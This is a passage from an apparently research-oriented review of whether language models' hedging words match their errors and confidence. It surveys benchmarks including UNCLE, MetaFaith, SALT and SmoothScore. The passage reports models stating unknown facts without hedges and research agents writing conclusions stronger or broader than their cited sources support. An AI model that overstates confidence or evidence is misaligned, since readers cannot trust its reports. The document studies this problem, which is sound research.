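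The lenient test therefore weakens the conclusion that hedges are spread evenly, but it doesn't explain the low recall. The models failed to hedge at least 94 percent of the unknown facts, and because half-remembered facts rarely count as unknown, most of those were facts the models were very unlikely to get right.

### Shorter answers and better instructions

Hedging might be harder in a paragraph than in a short answer. A model that can answer one question with "I'm not sure" may fail to mark its uncertainty when it writes about six facts at once. UNCLE's paired questions allow a direct comparison of short answers and paragraphs.

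The six open models did hedge more in short answers. They hedged between 2 and 7 percent of them, by the same kind of calculation as before, compared with 0.5 to 3.5 percent of the facts in long answers. Most of the extra hedges were on facts they knew. Recall stayed between 1.9 and 5.4 percent, and precision fell below the base rate for the Mistral and Qwen2 models. For instance, 31.2 percent of the facts Qwen2-7B hedged were unknown to it, compared with about half of all the facts.

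The short-answer precision figures for the four closed models don't fit the rest of the published results. GPT-4's precision and recall together imply that it hedged about 11 percent of the facts it knew. But it reportedly answered 95.1 percent of those facts correctly without a hedge, so it could have hedged at most 4.9 percent. The figures for GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-Chat have the same problem, so the very low short-answer precision figures, between 2.6 and 7.5 percent, are best set aside.

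Yang and colleagues also checked whether a model that hedged a fact in its short answer still hedged it in the paragraph, and found that it usually didn't. Mistral-7B hedged 14.3 percent of the facts only in the short answer and 0.2 percent in both. For the larger Mixtral-8x7B, the figures were 21.9 and 1.0 percent. These shares are higher than the main results imply for the same two models, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But in both sets of results, models hedge less in paragraphs, even when the facts are the same.

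The prompt might also be to blame, since a single sentence about uncertainty is easy to overlook. Yang and colleagues tried more elaborate prompts on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The first added ten handwritten examples of answers that expressed uncertainty. The second paired each such answer with an unhedged version. The third had the model write a draft and then revise the claims it was unsure of.

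| Llama-3-8B, long answers | Hedge recall | Hedge precision | Known facts stated correctly without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence instruction | 1.1% | 41.2% | 81.6% |
| Ten examples | 12.5% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Ten paired examples | 11.4% | 51.1% | 75.8% |
| Draft and revise | 12.4% | 37.2% | 73.2% |

The ten examples helped most. With them, Llama-3-8B's precision rose to 64.0 percent against a base rate of 38 percent, so it hedged unknown facts nearly three times as often as known ones. It still hedged only about one in eight of the unknown facts. Revising a draft led to just as many hedges on unknown facts, but precision was no better than chance, so asking a model to look again for doubtful claims did not help it find them. Mistral-7B gained less from the examples, reaching 7.0 percent recall and 50.6 percent precision against a base rate of 42 percent.

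The same kind of prompt had a very different effect on short answers. With paired examples, Llama-3-8B hedged 92.1 percent of the facts it didn't know, but it also hedged about 87 percent of the facts it knew (calculated from the published figures). Of the facts it hedged, 39.8 percent were ones it didn't know, which is almost exactly the share among all the facts. The model seems to have learned from the examples to sound unsure, but not which facts to sound unsure about.

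### What the hedges are about

A hedge may be about something the model doesn't know and still be too broad to be useful. In LoGU, Yang and colleagues studied which topics models were uncertain about in biographies, using GPT-4o to assign each uncertain statement to one of eight topic categories.

Models that were only prompted often wrote that they lacked information about someone's personal life, such as "I have no detailed information about Annabel's early life." After LoGU's training, which a later section describes, the models were more likely to write that they were not sure when Annabel was born. Dates accounted for 26 percent of the uncertain statements from the trained Mistral-7B and 39 percent of those from the trained Llama-3-8B, and almost none were about personal life.

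A broad statement of missing knowledge does little to prevent errors in the details, because an answer can include one about someone's early life and still give a wrong birth year in the next sentence. Such statements are also hard to score. UNCLE checks for uncertainty about each named fact, so a sentence about "early life" could count as a hedge on several facts or on none.

When the models hedged on things they did know, the hedges weren't concentrated in any one category, such as dates or awards, either before or after training. A reader therefore couldn't learn to ignore the hedges on one topic.

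LoGU also gives hedge precision for three kinds of answers: biographies of 500 people, answers to questions on 38 broader topics (LongFact), and descriptions of things that came up in real conversations with chatbots (WildHallu). The table shows the results for models prompted to express uncertainty. The first figure in each pair is for Mistral-7B and the second for Llama-3-8B.

| Questions | Plain claims that were wrong | Hedge precision |
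|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 56% / 46% | 77% / 65% |
| WildHallu | 25% / 21% | 49% / 46% |
| LongFact | 12% / 11% | 30% / 30% |

Precision fell as the models made fewer errors, much as it would if the hedges were random. Mistral-7B's precision of 77 percent on biographies and 30 percent on LongFact therefore doesn't show that it hedged more skillfully on biographies. On all three sets, however, precision was higher than the share of unhedged claims that were wrong, and on LongFact more than twice as high. These results look more encouraging than UNCLE's.

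Part of the difference probably comes from how LoGU tests claims. Yang and colleagues checked plain claims as written, including easy ones such as a person's profession, but judged hedged claims using the short questions described earlier. To find out whether the hedges beat chance, one would have to test the plain claims with the same kind of short questions and count how many the model missed. LoGU suggests that prompted hedges carry some information, but without that comparison it doesn't show how much.

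### Single answers from newer models

More recent evidence comes from questions that call for one fact. Models don't have to choose which of several claims to hedge, but their answers can still show whether they hedge more when they are wrong.

*Wrong with Confidence*, a study from Metropolitan University in Bangladesh, tested five models with public weights on 142 factual questions in May 2026: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and two generations of Gemma. The researchers registered their hypotheses before scoring the answers. The prompt asked for accurate and concise answers without mentioning uncertainty, so any hedging was unprompted.

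Each question appeared in two forms, one complete and one missing a crucial detail. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions and guessed on the rest. The last column below is calculated from the published rates for the first two rows.

| Questions | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | All answers that were wrong | Hedged answers that were wrong |
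|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 22.3% | 8.2% | 39.1% | 64% |
| Detail missing | 27.3% | 16.4% | 52.0% | 64% |
| Both | 24.7% | 11.1% | 44% | 64% |

On the complete questions, the models hedged wrong answers almost three times as often as right ones. Of the hedged answers, 64 percent were wrong, compared with 39 percent of all answers. That ratio, about 1.6, is better than the ratio for most of the models in UNCLE. The models hedged 22 percent of their wrong answers, and this recall is also far above UNCLE's 6 percent. The two recall figures aren't directly comparable, though, because *Wrong with Confidence* counts any wrong answer, while UNCLE counts only facts that the model repeatedly fails to supply. The questions and models also differ.

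The hedges still missed most errors. AUROC was 0.56, only slightly better than chance, mainly because most answers had no hedge, whether they were right or wrong. About 70 percent of the pairs that AUROC compares would therefore be ties.

Some questions left out details needed to answer them. A model that answers "Of which tribe was this chief?" has to guess which chief the question means, which is an obvious reason for doubt. Yet the models hedged their wrong answers to these questions only slightly more often than their wrong answers to complete ones, and the difference could be due to chance. The models mentioned the missing context or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers. A similar failure might occur in a biography when two people share a name, since the model could pick one and write a whole paragraph without mentioning the choice.

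The five models differed considerably in how often they hedged wrong answers. Gemma 4 31B hedged 39 percent of them, compared with 19 percent for the older Gemma 3 27B and 18 percent for Nemotron 3 Super. The newer Gemma may be better at recognizing its errors, or it may hedge more of everything. The study doesn't give each model's hedging rate for right answers, so it's unclear which explanation is correct.

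The results depend on what counts as a hedge. The two raters counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but scored "likely" and "generally" as plain statements. With a broader definition, they would have counted more hedges, though not necessarily better-placed ones. They agreed only moderately at first, but perfectly after rereading the definitions and scoring the wording again.

#### When another system chooses the hedges

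Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, report a much clearer relation between wording and accuracy, but the model that wrote the answers had help. Their system answers questions using facts from a database, some of which are deliberately wrong or missing. Before answering, a language model writes short notes based on its training, and repeats this six times to identify which notes it produces consistently.

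A small separate model then estimated whether each note was true and labeled it "I am confident," "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly." Pham Van and Tran trained this small model on notes they had fact-checked against their dataset and Wikidata. They left the language model itself unchanged and gave it the question, the database facts and the labeled notes. It wrote an answer that distinguished the database facts from its own knowledge, following instructions to match the confidence expressed in the labels.

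The table shows how often the model's statement of its own knowledge was correct, depending on the words it used.

| Wording in the final answer | Qwen3.5-35B: answers | Correct | Llama-3.1-8B: answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or similar | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe" or similar | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure" or similar | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
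| No such phrase | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

For both models, accuracy fell as the wording became less certain. Someone reading Qwen's answers would have good reason to check a claim marked "not sure" before one marked "I am confident." This shows that an ordinary language model can express useful confidence information in its wording when something else supplies it, but not that the model would have chosen those words by itself.

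Even with this help, Qwen used none of the phrases in about two-thirds of its answers. Calculated from the table, only about 14 percent of its wrong statements came with a hedge such as "I believe" or "not sure," while 13 percent came with an expression of confidence and about 73 percent with neither. Llama used the phrases more often and hedged about 41 percent of its wrong statements, but it also hedged about 22 percent of the correct ones. Each model saw the same 675 questions with four versions of the facts, so the answers are not all independent.

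The phrases reflected how useful a note was as well as how likely it was to be true. The small model received a higher reward for stating a note that would help answer the question than for stating one that was true but irrelevant. If it gave two notes each a 50 percent chance of being true, it would state the useful one at 67 percent confidence and the unimportant one at 20 percent. The first would become "I believe" and the second "I am not sure, but possibly." In a biography, this would tend to put the strongest hedges on minor details, which is one of the habits UNCLE aims to avoid.

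The hedges on the notes made the answers more accurate. When Pham Van and Tran labeled every note "I am confident," the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones fell from 45.3 to 38.3 for Qwen and from 35.0 to 25.7 for Llama. False notes were more likely to mislead the model when every note had the same label.

The system could also warn the reader that the database and the model disagreed. Qwen reported a conflict in 77 percent of cases where the relevant fact was wrong, and in 13 percent of cases where the facts were right. Such a warning is more specific than "probably" because it identifies the two answers to compare. But it requires a second source, which a model writing a biography from memory doesn't have.

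### Long answers from 2026 models

Tests of which claims current models hedge in long answers are hard to find. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* is from July 2026, but as noted earlier, its method can't be used for biographies.

AI developers also test how their models handle uncertainty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to the system card (the developer's report on its tests) for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, describes three benchmarks of factual questions. The model answers without web search, and graders mark each answer correct, incorrect or uncertain. The main score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones. If an uncertain answer scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 50 percent chance of being right.

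This scoring discourages wild guesses, and the guide also advises against vague or heavily hedged answers meant to dodge controversy. But a single grade for each answer can't show whether the hedges are attached to the right claims.

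## Do hedges follow the model's own confidence?

Hedges follow the model's own confidence only loosely. When a model answers the same prompt several times, the claims that change between answers are more likely to be wrong, but the wording of a single answer gives little indication of which claims those are. Readers can learn something about the model's confidence from whether a sentence has a hedge at all, but very little from whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly".

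### Estimating confidence claim by claim

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways of using repeated answers to estimate a model's confidence in each claim.

One of them is LUQ, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. To score the claim that Elin Marsk was born in 1911, the evaluator has the model write the biography several more times from the same prompt. For each new biography, a small language model trained to compare texts estimates the probabilities that the biography supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. LUQ divides the probability of support by the sum of the probabilities of support and contradiction, then averages the results across the new biographies. The original version scores whole sentences, and a variant called LUQ-atomic scores atomic claims. The table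 uses invented numbers for five new biographies.

| New biography | Supports 1911 | Contradicts 1911 | LUQ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 1911 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Gives 1911 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Gives 1914 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Gives 1908 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Gives no birth year | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The last biography doesn't mention the year, yet it adds 0.60 to the total because LUQ divides one tiny probability by the sum of two. A simpler score uses only the "supports" column, so a biography that omits the year lowers the claim's score, which comes to 0.39. Bouchard and colleagues found that this simpler score separated right claims from wrong ones better than LUQ's ratio for every model and dataset they tried. A claim that a model leaves out of its other biographies may therefore be a little more doubtful than one it repeats.

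Long-form semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the new biographies with short questions. A language model turns the claim into a question, such as "In what year was Elin Marsk born?", and the model under test answers it several times. The evaluator groups the answers by meaning and calculates how spread out they are:

entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If three of six answers give 1911, two give 1914 and one gives 1908, the entropy is 1.01. It would be 0 if all six agreed and 1.79 if all six differed.

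### How well do these scores find errors?

Bouchard and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, on 500 biographies and on 400 answers about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They collected ten extra answers to each prompt, though five would have worked almost as well. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models, using the best version of each method.

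| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each claim with new answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Turn each claim into a question | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Score whole sentences | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

Questions did badly partly because many claims can't be turned into a question with only one right answer. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". If the question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", the model can answer comedian, writer or presenter, and the variety lowers the score even though each answer is right. Their version also compares the answers only with each other, so if a biography puts Marsk at Lund and the model then answers "Oslo" six times, the claim about Lund gets a high score.

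In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) adapted 19 confidence estimates to long answers and found that a question-based method did best. This seems to conflict with Bouchard and colleagues' result, but the method checked whether the model's new answer matched the original claim, and it usually worked better with five questions per claim than with one. It was also compared with weaker alternatives, not with the direct comparison that did best for Bouchard and colleagues. The estimates worked less well on long answers than on short questions.

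Hedges based on a score with an AUROC of 0.75 would be useful, though far from perfect. In the biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72 percent of the claims were correct. When Bouchard and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring half, about 90 percent were correct, so the other half must have been about 54 percent correct. If the model had hedged that other half, about 46 percent of the hedged claims would have been wrong (precision), compared with 28 percent of all claims, and the hedges would have covered about 82 percent of the errors (recall). No model in UNCLE had a recall above 6 percent, although UNCLE defines doubtful facts more narrowly.

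That calculation assumes that someone has chosen a cut-off score to separate plain claims from hedged ones. The scores are poorly calibrated, so the cut-off can't be read directly from them. Bakman and colleagues tested whether a cut-off chosen on one set of questions caught the intended share of errors on another, and most methods did not do this reliably. When Llama-3-8B stated its confidence as a number, the cut-off missed its target by 17 percentage points on average, even when both sets of questions came from the same source.

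#### Ranking claims within one answer

A reader usually has one biography and wants to know which of its claims to check. An AUROC calculated across many biographies can be high merely because claims about famous people get higher scores than claims about obscure ones. Bouchard and colleagues report one AUROC for each model and dataset, which appears to pool claims from different answers, so an AUROC of 0.75 may overstate how well the method works within a single text.

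SALT, the benchmark in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, measures the two separately. Its main tests cover more than 50 models and include multiplying matrices, predicting a program's output, writing the complement of a DNA sequence and listing all the animals in a passage. The confidence scores come mostly from the probability the model gave each piece of text while writing it, and they don't require repeated answers.

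Within single answers, the scores for many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 on individual items, such as one number in a matrix. At the lower end of that range, the scores are useless for finding the error. Whole lines were easier to rank than single items, at least when the ranking combined different answers. Bouchard and colleagues, however, found claims easier to rank than sentences. Their finding is more relevant to biographies, because a row of numbers has little in common with a sentence. In both studies, asking the model to state its confidence worked less well than the best scores based on its behavior.

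SALT also compared ordinary models with versions of the same size trained to reason step by step before answering. Reasoning raised accuracy by 78 percent and reduced calibration error by 61 percent, but it lowered AUROC by 23 percent. These are relative changes, so an AUROC of 0.75 would fall to about 0.58. Prompting ordinary models to reason had similar but weaker effects on accuracy and AUROC. Calibration improved because accuracy rose. A model that is nearly always confident becomes better calibrated when it is right more often, even if its confidence no longer helps identify its errors.

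The ranking may be worse because SALT scores only the final answer. A model that has reached 135 in its reasoning can copy the number with near certainty even if the reasoning was wrong. Sampling the reasoning again along with the answer might still reveal the uncertainty, but SALT didn't test this.

### Putting that confidence into words

The studies so far show what an evaluator can learn about a model's confidence from outside. In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested whether the model's own wording expresses that confidence. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini on two sets of one-fact questions, using the faithfulness score explained earlier with 20 new answers to each question.

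With an ordinary prompt, the models didn't hedge, even on questions where their answers varied widely. Their cMFG, the faithfulness score averaged over confidence levels, was between 0.52 and 0.57. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5. When the prompt told the models to hedge if uncertain, Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 on questions that were often about obscure people and works, but only 0.59 on questions that users had typed into a search engine.

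Yona and colleagues then added examples for each model, with two plain answers it was sure of and two hedged answers it was unsure of. On the first set of questions, GPT-4's score rose from 0.58 to 0.63, while Gemini Ultra's fell from 0.70 to 0.53. Even in two of the best results, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly related. The models hedged some answers they gave consistently and plainly stated others that kept changing.

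Newer models haven't clearly improved on this. Yona and colleagues (2026) report scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models, and by the earlier calculation, writing "probably" in front of every answer would score 0.71.

#### MetaFaith

The largest test of this kind, *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), gave 16 models questions from ten datasets on subjects from general knowledge to mathematics. Average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without any instruction to express uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with whichever of several simple instructions worked best on each dataset. The exact wording of the instruction made little consistent difference.

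Liu and colleagues also tried three techniques meant to align confidence with accuracy, and two of them lowered cMFG sharply. On the obscure-fact questions, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one and to 0.21 with the other. They conclude that aligning confidence with accuracy can make wording less faithful.

The measure may cause part of the drop. For answers with one claim, cMFG can't go below 0.25 if a model's confidence covers the whole range from 0 to 1, because even the worst wording is sometimes close to the model's confidence. Scores of 0.13, and 0.00 for Gemini 2.0 Flash on one dataset, suggest that some confidence levels contained no answers, a problem Gani and colleagues later tried to fix with cMFG*.

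To improve the wording, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write prompts based on metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking. The most successful type described the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging language. Any model that follows instructions can use these prompts without further training. They raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction, mostly without reducing accuracy. Human annotators preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple instruction 83 percent of the time.

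Liu and colleagues also removed the description of the model's self-awareness and kept the hedging examples. The table shows the results on the obscure-fact questions. A range means that the two writers' prompts gave different averages.

| Model | Simple instruction | Hedging examples only | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
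| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

The hedging examples alone account for about half to three-quarters of the improvement. The rest could come from better self-assessment or from more hedging. By the earlier calculation, attaching "about even" to every answer would also score 0.75, matching the best result in the table. These scores therefore don't show that the prompts put hedges on the right answers.

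### Does "probably" express more confidence than "possibly"?

All these scores rely on how people read hedges. A model that used "perhaps" whenever it was 90 percent confident and "likely" whenever it was 60 percent confident would score badly, but a reader who learned its habits could still tell how confident it was. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility in May 2026 with 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five sizes of Qwen3, on 11 datasets.

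For each hedge, they calculated its marker internal confidence, the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contain it:

marker internal confidence = total confidence of sentences with the hedge ÷ number of those sentences

They did this separately for each model and dataset, left out hedges that appeared fewer than ten times, and treated "no hedge" as its own marker. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-32B.

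| Hedge | Obscure facts | Very hard facts | Spotting false answers | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "Likely" | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "Might" | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "Possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

On the first set, the model's confidence differs by 0.16 between "probably" and "possibly", about as much as the typical spread among sentences with the same hedge. On the second, the model is more confident when it writes "might" than when it writes "probably". The task matters more than the word in most of these comparisons. For example, the model is much more confident when it writes "possibly" in an answer about school science than when it writes "probably" in an answer about an obscure film. Confidence differs clearly between hedges only on the third set.

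Liu and Cohan used seven measures to check whether this held for all the models. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the hedges' confidence values was 8% to 29% of their average. For an average of 0.70, that would be a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.20. The models' confidence in individual sentences ranged from 0 to 1 on most tasks, so a lack of uncertain answers doesn't explain the hedges' narrow range.

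Two measures show how well a hedge's average confidence predicts the confidence of new sentences that contain it. The typical error was 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different dataset. A third measure showed that the same hedge's average often shifted between datasets, partly in line with the datasets' difficulty. For seven of the 13 models, the correlation between a hedge's average confidence and the model's accuracy on the dataset was above 0.6. The corresponding correlation with cMFG was positive for some models and negative for others.

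The remaining measure compares the order of the hedges, from least to most confident, across datasets. The results looked more encouraging at first, with a median correlation of 0.77 for the 13 models, where 1 means that the order never changes.

#### Hedged and unhedged sentences

That stability came largely from the sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan excluded "no hedge" from the ranking, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models and the median dropped to 0.39. It fell from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The correlation barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B and rose from 0.68 to 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B.

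A single marker that always comes first can make a random order look stable. If three hedges are in random order on each dataset and "no hedge" is always at the top, the expected rank correlation is 0.6. With six hedges, it is 0.375. The models' original scores were often higher than these values, so the hedges probably had some consistent order, but the scores that include "no hedge" overstate how consistent it was.

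For most models, whether a sentence is hedged indicates the model's confidence more reliably than which hedge it uses. Readers would therefore do better to treat "probably", "likely" and "possibly" as the same warning than to rank claims by them. But a hedge doesn't always mean lower confidence. On school science, GPT-5's sentences with "likely" had an average confidence of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for its unhedged sentences.

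Some individual examples are hard to interpret. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was uncertain that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, yet its intrinsic confidence in this sentence was 1.0. This score doesn't necessarily mean the hedge was misplaced, because the judge model compared the 20 new answers with the full sentence, hedge included. If all 20 were equally unsure about Belgrade, they would agree with the sentence, and the method would record consistent doubt as complete confidence. The study also counts "often" as a hedge in GPT-5's statement that colder oceans are "often" more hostile to algae, but the word mainly changes the content of the claim.

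Liu and Cohan also tried a metacognitive prompt adapted from MetaFaith on four models, and the hedges became harder to tell apart for all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the relative spread of the hedges' confidence values fell from 0.29 to 0.13. This is further reason to suspect that such prompts improve cMFG partly by producing more hedges in the middle of the scale.

The study is less informative about long answers because its prompt asked for one sentence if possible and at most two or three, with no more than one hedge per sentence. The hedge limit probably mattered little, since three models tested without it still averaged only slightly more than one hedge per sentence. The length limit matters more, because the models in UNCLE hedged less in paragraphs than in short answers.

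### Why is there a gap?

There are three plausible explanations for why a model's wording doesn't follow its confidence more closely. Models may imitate human hedging without connecting it to their own uncertainty, training may favor assertive answers, or a model may commit to a sentence before its uncertainty affects the wording. All three could be partly true.

People hedge according to what they know, but a model trained on their writing gets only their words. It could learn from biographies to write "probably" before medieval birth dates, even before a date that it always gives correctly. This would explain why hedges vary with the task and why examples of hedging language had such a large effect in MetaFaith. It also fits UNCLE, where examples led Llama-3-8B to hedge most of its short answers, including those it knew. This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies changed how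 hedges appear in the training text while keeping the facts the same.

The second explanation is easier to test because some developers publish models at several stages of training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to answer requests, often by rewarding the answers that people or other models rate higher. If those answers sound certain, the model may learn to sound certain regardless of its confidence. Liu and colleagues tested three 7- or 8-billion-parameter models at different stages. The last column shows the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets.

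| Model and stage | cMFG with best instruction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5, base | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Tulu 3, trained on example answers | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Tulu 3, then trained on preferences | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Liu and colleagues emphasize the rise in cMFG and suggest that reinforcement learning helps models follow instructions to express uncertainty. But in all three families, the correlations between wording and confidence were lower after the later training than at the first stage shown. Both could be true if the training made models more willing to hedge on request but less selective about where. However, only the values of 0.65 and 0.40 differ clearly from zero, and they compare whole datasets, not claims within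 an answer. This is the most direct evidence for any of the three explanations, but it doesn't show that a preference for assertive answers is the cause, because nobody varied what the training rewarded.

The third explanation is that, because a model writes from left to right, its uncertainty may appear too late for it to hedge easily. In "She was probably born in 1911", the hedge comes before the year, but the model's uncertainty may become apparent only when it has to choose between 1911 and 1914. By then it has already written "She was born in". It could still add "I think" afterwards, but that would interrupt a sentence that began as a plain statement.

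If this were the main problem, letting models revise their answers should help, but the results are mixed. MetaFaith had models answer and then revise, which raised cMFG from 0.57 to 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.59 to 0.63 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Revising made no difference for Llama 3.1 70B and slightly lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In UNCLE, revised drafts had more hedges, but for Llama-3-8B the hedges were placed no better than chance.

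SALT provides experimental evidence that text a model has already written affects what it writes next. Inserting errors into the earlier part of a model's DNA sequence led the model to make more mistakes later, even though each letter could be worked out without the previous ones. The experiment did not measure hedges. A closer test would compare hedges placed before a claim with hedges placed after it, to see which follow the model's confidence better.

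## Do research reports hedge the conclusions their sources leave open?

AI research reports often don't hedge conclusions that their sources leave open. In October 2026, researchers tested seven AI systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. Between 23 and 93 percent of the reports' main conclusions were materially stronger or broader than the cited documents justified, depending on the system and the set of questions. Instructions to match conclusions to the evidence more than halved that share for the two systems that received them, but only when the systems also had the full text of their sources.

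Unlike a claim in a biography written from memory, a conclusion in a report may need a hedge even if it is true, the model repeats it consistently and a cited source supports it, because other sources may disagree or the result may hold only under certain conditions. The strength and scope of the conclusion should match the cited documents taken together.

### What a citation check misses

Most checks of reports test whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) used a judge model to check this in reports by four commercial systems on 100 questions. The cited source fully supported the claim in 71 percent of claim–source pairs for OpenAI's system, 69 percent for Qwen's, 56 percent for Perplexity's and 55 percent for Gemini's.

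*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared each statement with every source the answer listed, so a statement could pass even if it cited the wrong one. By this more lenient test, 12.5 percent of relevant statements from GPT-5's deep research mode were unsupported by any listed source, compared with 97.5 percent of those from Perplexity's.

These are serious failures, but fixing them would not put hedges on the right conclusions. Suppose a report says that Elin Marsk's field guide transformed the study of Arctic mosses, and accurately cites a Swedish review for this claim. If the report also cites two reviews that found hardly anyone outside Sweden used the guide, the conclusion needs the words "in Sweden". Both checks would miss this because they require only one supporting source.

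### From a report to a score

Singha Roy and colleagues built a method called SmoothScore to find such conclusions. A model first copies a report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, each as a passage of one to three sentences. The prompt requires the model to include every nearby qualifier, condition and contrasting clause so that hedges stay attached. If the model can't include them coherently, it must skip the conclusion.

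Two agents then read each document the report cites. A support agent collects findings that back the conclusion, and a skeptic agent collects findings that contradict or limit it. The skeptic also records evidence for limits already stated in the conclusion, so that the judge can check whether the report understated them. Both agents must quote the document exactly.

Next, a model groups the findings by the aspect of the conclusion they bear on. In the earlier example about image generators, one aspect was how well the two approaches perform, and another was how easily each fits into language model training. Emu3's win in human ratings and its lower score in another test both belong under performance, so the judge can weigh them against each other.

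The judge, GPT-5, scores each conclusion by the smallest change that would make it faithful to this evidence.

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat, but leave the conclusion as it is |
| 3 | Change the conclusion's strength, scope or comparison |
| 4 | Narrow it substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace it with a different conclusion |

A score of 3 or more counts as material smoothing, and 4 or more as severe.

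The number of findings on each side doesn't decide the score. One report predicted that a form of reinforcement learning would become a mainstream part of training models to reason. The agents found 61 pieces of evidence for this and 77 against, but the conclusion scored only 2. Most of the evidence against it showed that the method had limits or alternatives, and a method can become mainstream despite both. The same evidence would have counted for much more against a prediction that the method would replace all others.

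### Seven systems on four sets of questions

Singha Roy and colleagues used 125 open-ended questions from four benchmarks: ResearcherBench, ScholarQA-CS2, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. They tested four general models with web search from OpenAI and Anthropic, the commercial research agent Gemini Deep Research, and the open research agents DR Tulu and QUEST. The table gives each system's range across the four benchmarks. The first two columns are calculated from the published scores.

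| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more | Cited pages the system opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 9–19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 16–30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 1–4% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% | 29–74% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% | Under 1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | Unknown |

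Gemini also wrote the longest reports and usually cited the most documents, but the amount of material does not seem to explain the smoothing. When Singha Roy and colleagues compared reports by the same system, those that cited more documents were not noticeably more smoothed.

They describe three recurring patterns, with these examples.

| Pattern | What the report concluded | What its sources showed | Score |
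|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported composition | Three ways of saving computation, used together, ensure that very large models stay fast | Each can save computation in some settings, but nobody had tested the combination | 3 |
| Scope expansion | Models built on self-attention need far fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting | This was true in some comparisons, but such models are often as large or larger and can overfit more when data is scarce | 4 |
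| Premature closure | A training method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of institutions having different kinds of data, while "strictly preserving" privacy | The method reduces both problems but eliminates neither | 5 |

Adding "probably" to these conclusions would not help the reader much. The first needs a statement that the combination is untested, the second needs the conditions under which it holds, and the third should describe a reduction rather than a solution. The most useful qualifier in a report is often a statement of what the evidence doesn't cover, and a model can't write one without information about that evidence.

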